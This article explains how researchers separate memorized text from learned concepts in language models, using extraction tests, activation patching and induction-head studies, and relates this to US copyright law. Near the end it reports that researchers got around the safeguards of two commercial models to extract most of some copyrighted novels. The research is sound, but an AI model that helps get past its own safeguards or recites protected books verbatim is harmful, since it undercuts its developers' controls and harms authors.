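# Separating learned concepts from memorized wording inside neural networks

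## What are the two things to be separated, and why does the law care?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After training on an enormous amount of text, it can use ideas that appeared in many texts, and it can sometimes repeat a particular text word for word. Copyright law treats these abilities differently because it protects a novel's wording, and some other parts of how the story is told, but not the ideas in it.

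In the lawsuits over AI training, each side tends to apply one half of that description to the whole model. Plaintiffs such as book authors describe models as giant copy machines, while defendants, mostly technology companies, describe them as "statistical correlations" with no creative work inside (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). Both sides are making claims about what a network contains, and researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, have tools for examining this. It is much less clear whether these tools can distinguish a learned idea from memorized wording, or whether a court could use the answer.

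### One novel, three abilities

Many models can recite at least some of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which makes it a convenient example. J. K. Rowling's first sentence introduces Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive. A model given that sentence up to "perfectly normal" will probably add "thank you very much". The Stanford AI Lab reports in a blog post on verbatim memorization that most models with around seven billion weights have memorized the line.

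Cooper and colleagues got much more text out of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model that Meta released for anyone to download. They typed in "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let the model continue, feeding its own output back in. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they supplied the next chapter heading there. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

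Few books are like this. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, as far as their method could detect. They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, from the same Llama model.

A model like Llama can also summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* and write a new story about an orphan who learns he belongs to a hidden world of magic. What does the network have to store to do each?

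Reciting the page is by far the most demanding task. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a model giving each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce a given 50-token passage only about once in 200 tries, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. General knowledge of English helps a bit, for example in predicting "much" after "thank you very", but it doesn't help with the name Dursley or the other places on the page where Rowling could have written something else. To get those right, the network has to hold enough information about this particular book.

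To summarize the plot, a model needs to know the characters and the main events in order, but none of the novel's sentences, and it can word the summary differently each time. It could even have learned the plot from reviews and study guides instead of the novel. Writing the new story requires knowing even less, only what many fairy tales and school stories have in common, so a model trained without *Harry Potter* could most likely still do it.

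A summary alone doesn't reveal whether the network stored the full text or only the plot, which is why researchers look inside the network. A network with the full text could, in principle, condense it into the same summary that a network with only the plot would produce.

### What the network is made of

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. The network computes new activations for each input and discards them afterwards. So if a model recites a page that isn't in its prompt, the information has to come from the weights.

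Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability, set out the standard picture. For each token position the model carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to that list twice:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

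Here $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Because each step is an addition, researchers can split the final state into contributions from individual components.

Attention heads compute the $\text{Attn}$ term by moving information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. One well-studied type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Given the sequence A B C A B, it makes the model more likely to output C. Such a head can help a model repeat a paragraph the user has just pasted in, even if the weights hold nothing about that paragraph, so repeating a text isn't always a sign of having memorized it.

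The $\text{MLP}$ term comes from the MLP layer, which processes every position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading that most later work on storage starts from. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for the MLP layer.) Leaving out constant terms, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it as a sum:

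$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The input $x$ is the state at one position. Each key $k_i$ is a pattern, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input resembles that pattern. In the original transformer, the function $\phi$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result sets how strongly the layer adds the matching value $v_i$ to the residual stream. A layer therefore works like a large table of rules, each of the form "if the text looks like this, add that".

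*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". An MLP entry there has a key that matches the combination, and its value raises the score of "Prize". Real networks are much messier, but this is roughly what it would mean for a phrase to be stored in the weights.

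Geva and colleagues found that keys correspond to patterns in the training text, and that values favour the tokens likely to come next, particularly in the upper layers. Keys in the lower layers tend to capture shallow patterns, while those in the upper layers capture more semantic ones. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to separate wording from meaning, but both kinds of pattern are stored in the same kind of component, and nothing in the design of a transformer separates them.

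The word "store" can also mislead, because a layer's output mixes many entries at once. Barez and colleagues describe how a single neuron, which here means one key and its value, often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A model is therefore unlikely to have one place that holds only what relates to Rowling.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. The crudest way is ablation, which means switching the component off and seeing what the model can no longer do. In the Nobel example, setting the MLP entry's output to zero would stop the model from completing the phrase. Heimersheim and Nanda think it is slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over many texts, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

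Ablation is imprecise because one activation can carry several pieces of information. For example, a model should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of this information could spoil the answer, and the experimenter wouldn't know which loss was responsible.

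Activation patching avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. They repeat this for every layer. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify the parts that track the language.

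Barez and colleagues define the size of the effect as $M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$, where $M$ is some score of the output. In a made-up example, if "Rome" normally scores 6 points higher than "Paris" and the patch cuts that lead to 1, the layer's effect is 5.

The Stanford AI Lab used a version of this on the Dursley sentence. They replaced internal states one by one with states from a randomly chosen prompt and checked whether the model still produced "thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the opening of the prompt, including a state at "Dursley" in layer 9. The word "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had just produced. The lab suggests that a model may memorize only some of the tokens in a passage and produce the rest using its general knowledge of the language.

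Results like these are easy to over-interpret, and they depend on whether the experimenter breaks a component or restores it. In the Nobel example, breaking the attention head breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. But if the prompt is two random words and the experimenter restores only the head's output, "Prize" doesn't come back, because the information about "Peace" is missing. Restoring the MLP entry's output does bring it back. An experimenter who only restored components would therefore miss the head.

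Networks also have backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, and cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. So if a model can still recite a passage after researchers ablate a component, that component may well have been involved in the recitation.

### Two legal questions

The first legal question is whether the material that someone took is idea or expression. Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", in whatever form the author presents it. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for a group of western states, also excludes facts. Rowling's first page is therefore expression, and the bare theme of an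 orphan discovering magic is an idea. The plot summary is harder to classify. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that a factual news article gets "thin" protection, which covers only literal or nearly identical copying, while a novel gets "thick" protection, which can extend to its characters and narrative structure even after heavy rewording. A detailed enough summary might therefore take expression even if it copies no sentences, and courts must decide how much detail is enough.

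The other question is whether an object that holds the work counts as a "copy". Section 101 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known ...". People must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, with a machine if necessary, and the work must stay fixed for more than a transitory time. Printed books and stacks of punch cards both qualify. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that a model is also a copy of any text it has memorized. Haviv and colleagues doubt this. They compare the model to an encrypted file that nobody has the key to, which contains all the information but arguably isn't a copy. Courts have not settled the matter.

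These questions are separate, but they are easy to confuse, especially when the evidence for both is a model reciting a page. According to the congressional report printed alongside section 102, an original work can exist without any copy, as when somebody improvises and nobody records it, and a copy can embody something that isn't an original work. A model might hold a memorized list of names and telephone numbers in a stable form, but copyright would protect nothing in a plain list like that. Even the two answers together don't decide a lawsuit, because a defendant can still argue fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

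### The hypothesis

Interpretability research distinguishes concept representations from stored token sequences. A concept representation is an internal state that stays much the same when the wording or language changes but the meaning doesn't. A stored token sequence is whatever in the weights lets a model reproduce one particular passage. This resembles the legal distinction between ideas and expression, so one could argue that concept representations hold ideas, stored token sequences hold expression, and a tool that separates the first from the second also separates ideas from expression.

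If that is right, the tool would help most with distinguishing idea from expression. It would help only indirectly with deciding whether the model is a copy, by showing that a passage is in the weights in some stable form. A judge would still have to decide whether that form satisfies section 101.

The argument depends on two different claims. The first is about networks, that they store concepts and passages separately enough for a tool to tell them apart. The Dursley sentence gives some reason to question this. The Stanford AI Lab found that the model still produced the memorized ending when they changed the family's name to Weasley or Slytherin and reworded parts of the opening. Verbatim recall therefore seems to depend partly on something more abstract than the prompt's exact wording.

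The other is a match between what researchers and the law mean by "concept", which no experiment on a network can establish alone. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised across different contexts. Harry Potter fits that definition, because a model could represent him in the same way whether the prompt was in English or French. But a sufficiently developed character can be protected expression. The word "concept" in section 102(b) therefore can't mean quite the same thing, and a tool that correctly classified him as a concept under the researchers' definition would perhaps be wrong under the law.

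## How do we know that a text was memorized and not worked out afresh?

To study how a network stores passages, researchers need a list of passages it has memorized and, for comparison, some it hasn't. They can't get this list by inspecting the weights. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorization as a property of the model, in that it gives an unusually high probability to a particular sequence from its training data. Extraction is the model outputting that sequence, which an outsider can observe. In practice researchers infer memorization from extraction, so any mistake in the inference affects the list and every experiment that uses it.

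### The prefix-and-suffix test

In the standard test, a researcher splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first $k$ tokens (the prefix), and lets it continue. If the model's next $k$ tokens match the rest of the passage exactly, the passage counts as memorized. Most studies use 50 tokens, or about 38 words, for each half. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so the researcher uses greedy decoding, which makes the model take the most likely token every time.

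Checking only the greedy continuation can miss text that the model would readily produce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tried this test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model. The greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the passage did not count as memorized. With ordinary random sampling, the model would produce the exact text about one time in seven.

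Probabilistic extraction measures that chance directly. If the real suffix is $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$, its probability is

$$p = P(x_1 \mid \text{prefix}) \times P(x_2 \mid \text{prefix}, x_1) \times \dots \times P(x_{50} \mid \text{prefix}, x_1, \dots, x_{49})$$

A researcher can find $p$ by running the model once over the real passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the real tokens, without sampling thousands of continuations.

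If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, as in the earlier example, it produces a 50-token suffix about once in 200 tries. At 99% per token, it produces the suffix 61% of the time, and at 50%, only about once in a quadrillion tries. Cooper and colleagues' study of books counts a suffix as extracted when $p$ is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model could also reach exactly 0.1% by giving 47 tokens a probability of 100% and the other three 10% each. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, and most fiction has more than three places in every 38 words where the author could have chosen differently, so a model that reaches 0.1% on a passage from a novel was probably trained on that page.

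### Matches without memorization

A model can reproduce some text word for word without having memorized it. The Stanford AI Lab describes a case involving Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. Given part of a list of medical abbreviations, the model continued it word for word, although the passage occurred only once in its training data. The lab had an earlier saved copy of the model, from before training reached the passage, and this copy produced the same continuation. The model must have worked it out from the format of the list and the names of the enzymes, which had appeared elsewhere in its training data.

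A model can also reproduce a passage by copying it from the prompt, which isn't evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 that it had never seen, and it did equally well on both. They found a similar problem in a method that other researchers had proposed. That method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a quotation, and counts the quotation as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the quotation. Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take passes this test, but so does a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Llama 2 13B, the model they used, was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing the test isn't evidence that it did.

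To estimate how often a model completes a passage it hasn't memorized, one study ran the same test on text the model can't have seen. It used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training set of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after the model's training. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length could therefore be text the model worked out afresh. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

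The unseen passages can also set the threshold for $p$. Suppose a researcher will accept one false alarm in a thousand. With 5,000 unseen passages, a candidate must then score higher than the fifth-highest of them. If the candidate were also unseen text of the same kind, it would be equally likely to land at any of the 5,001 ranks, so it would make the top five about 0.1% of the time. This rate is reliable only to the extent that the unseen passages resemble the candidates. A close match isn't always available. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new Sherlock Holmes stories, so a test of the existing ones has to use mysteries by other authors.

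### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Even among exact 50-token matches, the passages differ a lot in how the model could have come to produce them. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted a public list of everything that the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, had reproduced from their training data. The list uses prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. Their rules are simple:

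- **Recitation** is the reproduction of a sequence with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as a software licence or a Bible quotation.
- **Reconstruction** is the completion of a template, either a short phrase that keeps repeating or a series of numbers that counts upwards. A model can do this for a sequence it has never seen.
- **Recollection** is everything else: sequences that are neither common nor an obvious template.

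For rare sequences, how well the model predicts a sequence is a good guide to whether it has memorized that sequence. The cut-off is six because this guide works best at about six duplicates. It stops working for heavily duplicated text.

Recitation made up most of the memorized sequences at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of the memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, while reconstruction barely increased, apparently because even a small model can continue a simple pattern such as counting. Prashanth and colleagues also tried to predict which sequences a model would memorize, and did better with a separate statistical model for each category than with one for all three, which is decent evidence that the differences between the categories are real.

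Recollection is still partly a leftover category, because the rules for templates catch only two patterns and much of the recollected computer code follows others. Much of the recollected prose is legal or religious text, which we would expect to be common. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has learned slight variations on a familiar text, such as a different translation of the same verse. If so, a rare sequence might be mostly the same as a common one.

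The list is also a poor sample of the texts authors sue over, because the recited prose in it is largely web-page boilerplate, liturgy and legalese. A tool trained on such a list to recognise memorization may instead learn to recognise boilerplate, so it would need separate testing on novels.

### Comparing models trained with and without the text

The most direct way to find out whether a model needed to see a passage is to train it again without the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues made this into a measure in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained many models on different random parts of a dataset, so that some models saw a given text $x$ and others didn't, and took the difference in average accuracy:

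$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{accuracy on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} \;-\; \text{accuracy on } x \text{ without it}$$

If the models that saw a page predict 95% of its tokens correctly and the others predict 40%, the page scores 0.55, the difference between the two. Both groups might predict 95% of a multiplication table correctly, so it would score zero even though every model can recite it. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the experiments used 400 models, and the texts with high scores tended to be unusual, such as text in capitals, tables, bullet lists and pages in several languages.

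The measure can understate memorization of famous works. If a sentence from *Harry Potter* also appears on thousands of websites, removing one copy from the training data makes almost no difference, so the sentence gets a low score even if the model recites it perfectly. To measure how much the model's output depends on having seen Rowling's wording, the experimenter has to remove every copy, including slightly altered ones.

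Cost is the bigger obstacle, since nobody will train a leading model hundreds of times to check a paragraph. The Stanford AI Lab found a cheaper method. It continues training two copies of a partly trained model on the same ordinary data, but for one copy it inserts a chosen passage at regular intervals. The lab found that a model needs a fair number of repetitions before it memorizes a passage verbatim, and that better-trained models memorize more. Passages with their tokens shuffled into random order were harder for the later models to memorize. This fits the lab's suggestion that general knowledge of the language supplies some of the tokens, since the order shouldn't matter much if memorization were simple copying.

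Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining altogether. Their example is a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name is likely after this prefix, but it is a common placeholder and might be likely after many others. They therefore divide the probability of the suffix after its own prefix by its average probability after many prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

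$$\frac{P(\text{suffix} \mid \text{its own prefix})}{\text{average of } P(\text{suffix} \mid \text{random prefix})}$$

A high ratio means that the model produces the suffix in response to this prefix in particular. By this standard, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would label as memorized are merely common. This range is for the largest models tested from Llama and OPT, an older family of Meta models.

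That share is startling, but the ratio used to measure it was checked on only 50 passages. Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model once for each passage to get its true counterfactual score, and found a correlation of 0.71 between these scores and their ratio. All 50 suffixes were names, such as "United States of America", so it's hard to know whether the agreement would hold for 50 tokens of a novel.

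Another shortcut is to alter the prompt slightly and see whether the output gets much worse. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to the prompt cause an abrupt drop in how well OpenAI's GPT-4o completes a Shakespeare poem, but a gradual decline on a recent BBC text. The researchers applied the same idea to eight code-writing models on 19 sets of test problems. Two sets that many researchers suspected the models had memorized were among the less sensitive to changes in the prompt. But as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a sharp drop can also mean that the model never understood the problem. The test can also miss memorized text, since models still finished the Dursley sentence after the Stanford lab had changed the family's name.

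### Why models memorize, and how much they can hold

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that even a model that has learned the general patterns needs to memorize individual examples when the data contain many rare cases. For example, a program might learn to name birds from a million photographs, in which 200,000 kinds of picture appear only once each. Nothing else in the data gives the right name for such a picture, so if the program ignores it, it will probably get the next picture of that kind wrong. Each kind may account for only about one in a million future pictures, but together the 200,000 kinds could account for a fifth of them. The program also can't distinguish the one-off pictures that will prove useful from those that are freaks or mistakes, so it does best to memorize them all.

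Feldman's argument explains why memorization and good performance can go together, but it explains less about why a program can recite a novel. His proof concerns labels, and a program can remember that a certain picture shows a pipit without storing the whole picture. The first page of *Harry Potter* also isn't rare, so repetition better explains why it is memorized.

A model can memorize only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by treating memorization as compression. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model alone and 30 with the trained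 model added, the trained model has memorized 70 bits of it. A correct sum takes few bits with either model, so almost none of it counts as memorized.

Small models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, show how much a model can memorize. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits. As the number of strings grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight, and storing each weight at twice the precision raised it only slightly.

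That figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from training models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same general approach with random labels and estimated about 0.8 bits.

Even by the highest estimate, a model can't hold all its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of the text (somewhat more if it compresses the text well). But a model still has plenty of room for particular books. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. Stored uncompressed at 8 bits per character, it would need the capacity of about 600,000 weights, less than one in 100,000 of the weights in a 70-billion-weight model.

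Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. As they enlarged the training set, the share of passages they could extract fell until it equalled the share for unseen text. They concluded that generalization explained all the remaining extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* argues that this doesn't make extraction unreliable evidence of memorization in general. That seems right, since the result may not hold for heavily duplicated text such as popular novels.

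### What the book studies found

Cooper and colleagues looked for memorized passages by sliding a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computing $p$ for the second half (the suffix) of every window. For *Gatsby*, this gives about 27,000 windows. They then measured how much of the book lies in at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold. Half of their 200 books were a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used for training. They picked the other half by hand, including famous titles and books by authors suing Meta.

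Average memorization rates hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3, but practically all of Orwell's *1984*. Models differ just as much on a single book. With a threshold of 1%, the method extracts 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, 25% from the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% from Pythia 12B, although all three were trained on Books3. *The Alchemist* was in the randomly chosen half of the books. At the usual 0.1% threshold, the method extracts 49% of it from Llama 3.1 70B, but of two similarly sized models, it extracts 4% from DeepSeek's and 6% from Alibaba's.

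The result also depends on how much of the book the researcher supplies in each prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, prefixes of 50 tokens reveal about 12.5% of the text in Llama 3.1 70B, while prefixes of 800 tokens reveal nearly 80%.

To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books from 2025. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no window in the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* came within twelve orders of magnitude of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that didn't train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete a few short stretches, including a quotation from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. A model can therefore have memorized a passage that appears in a book without having learned it from that book.

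The 0.1% bar is very cautious. Cooper and colleagues compared each of four books in Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author. Once they had removed quotations from older works, no passage in the newer books had a probability above about $10^{-21}$. With that as the bar, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

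A model may have memorized a passage too weakly to recite it. A researcher who uses unrecited passages as the "not memorized" comparison may therefore include some that the model has memorized. Text written after the training date is a safer choice.

Exact matching also undercounts memorized text. Cooper and colleagues counted near-verbatim matches too, allowing up to five token changes in a 50-token suffix. There are too many possible variants to check them all, so they followed only the 20 most promising continuations at each step and added up the probabilities of those that ended close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a near-verbatim match. They could extract 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B this way, compared with 0.61% using greedy exact matching. In *Gatsby*, allowing near matches revealed 1,606 more sequences in Llama 2 70B. For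 1,289 of these, the exact text had no chance of appearing under their sampling rule, sometimes just because the model put a space after a dash. Such variants are little evidence that a model has learned the ideas rather than the wording.

All of these tests need access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't usually give for their commercial products. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the models' output. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the text when asked. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get around safeguards. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that nearly matched the book's wording and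 appeared in the same order as in the book.

Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures come from the most successful runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also aren't typical of books. The researchers mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less. Claude produced nearly all of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The researchers recovered nothing of a novel from July 2025, which none of the models could have seen.

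GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count as extraction. Its output did follow the novel's opening, mostly in different words, with the young knight Ser Waymar facing pale figures in a dark wood. Ahmed and colleagues are right not to call this extraction, but the model had clearly retained much of the scene.

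## Do models represent meaning separately from wording?

GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* kept the scene but few of Martin's sentences. The output alone can't show whether the network represents the scene separately from the wording.

Researchers use two checks for a concept representation. First, the internal state should stay the same when the text is reworded or translated, as the definition requires. Second, copying that state into the model's processing of an unrelated text should transfer the meaning without the original words or language. The second check matters because two activations can be similar without the model using the similarity.

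### Moving a meaning from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tried this with single words in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the same place in the lemon prompt, one layer at a time:

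- Up to layer 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "limone", which is Italian for "lemon".
- After that, it answered "libro", which is Italian for "book".

Between layers 12 and 16, the copy carried the output language but not yet the concept, so the model seems to determine the two in separate steps. The concept might still be tied to a language, though. The model might form a specifically German idea of a book and then apply a German-to-Italian rule to it. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" from prompts in several languages and inserted the average where the model was processing "lemon". Averaging improved the translations, whereas it should have muddled the concept if each language had its own version. The model could also write a definition of the averaged concept. Six other models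 gave similar results.

Whole sentences are harder. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages and badly between another. They copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied an activation from a successful prompt for a different sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, either copy could switch the output to English at layer 16. Which sentence the copy came from mattered only from layer 17 onward.

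The same boundary appeared in a test with multiple-choice questions about a passage, limited to questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Copying the activation from the correct run into the incorrect one gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question never gave accuracy much above chance. In two other models, the choice of English also came just before the content, though at different layers.

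The jump to 71% is weaker evidence about meaning than it looks, because the copied activation may contain little more than the letter of the right answer. In translation, the copied activation has to contain some information about the sentence itself, and the effect was small. When both prompts translated into the same language, copying from the right sentence raised a standard quality score by nearly 2 points out of 100 at layer 17, and copying from the wrong sentence lowered it by a little over 2.

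### Two routes for copying text

None of this involves exact wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested both meaning and wording by studying how models copy text from their prompts. They borrowed the idea from the psychology of reading that people can read a word either by sounding out its letters or by recognising it whole. Some people lose the first ability after a brain injury. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests that he could reach the word's meaning but not its spelling.

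The ordinary induction head, which Feucht and colleagues call a token induction head, corresponds to sounding out letters. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds a record of the previous token to each position (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026). In the sequence A B C A B, the position of C therefore records that B came before it, and at the final B the induction head attends to the position with that record. This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on nonsense.

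Feucht and colleagues proposed that other heads, which they call concept induction heads, copy a whole word or name at once. Their example is "waxwing", a bird whose name the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". To find such heads, they wrote a string of random tokens followed by a concept of several tokens, and then began to repeat it all:

$$x_1 \dots x_n \; c_1 c_2 \dots c_m \;\big|\; x_1 \dots x_n \; c_1$$

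A model that is copying should continue with $c_2$. In a corrupted version of the prompt, the researchers replaced everything before the bar with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy from. They then took the output of one head $h$ from the intact run, at the last random token before the final $c_1$, and patched it into the corrupted run. The head's concept-copying score is the average gain in the probability of $c_2$ over a set $C$ of 1,024 concepts:

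$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \Big[ P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}, h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}) \Big]$$

The choice of $c_2$ is what makes the score work. At the patched position, the next token is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time would help with "w" and not with "ax". A head that makes "ax" more likely has probably carried the whole word. For the token-copying score, Feucht and colleagues replaced the concept with random tokens $r_1 \dots r_m$ from a set $R$ and measured the very next one:

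$$\text{TokenCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \Big[ P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted}, h \text{ patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted}) \Big]$$

The researchers tested whether heads with high concept scores simply copy several tokens ahead, whatever those tokens are. They measured the gain for the second random token, $r_2$, and found that the largest gains were at least three times smaller than those for real concepts.

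Researchers gave every attention head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B two scores, one as a concept head and one as a token head. The heads that ranked highest on one score mostly did not rank highest on the other. The two scores were unrelated in Llama 3 and negatively correlated in the other three models. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and often appeared in late layers. When Llama 2 was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to the first piece of the word, "window", and its concept heads attended to the last piece, "ane". Earlier research suggests that models gather a word's meaning at its last piece.

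The division isn't perfect. One head in Llama 2 ranks third for token copying but also attends to the ends of words, and some of OLMo's concept heads scored highly for token copying earlier in training.

### What happens when researchers remove the heads

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words and asked for a second list with the words translated into English, replaced by synonyms or antonyms, capitalised, or repeated unchanged, depending on the task. One task used random tokens instead of words. They ablated the top-scoring heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text.

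Removing concept heads from Llama 2 harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not the copying of nonsense. When token heads were removed instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, presumably because either set of heads can do it. Together, these results are much better evidence than a single ablation, which might only have disrupted the most fragile task. Fragility can't explain why each removal harmed a task that survived the other.

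Llama 3 and OLMo behaved in a broadly similar way, although removing OLMo's concept heads also harmed its copying of nonsense. In Pythia, however, removing the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion or more for the other models, so its two routes may not have fully separated yet. If so, the separation develops with training and isn't built into transformers, and researchers would have to check for it in each model.

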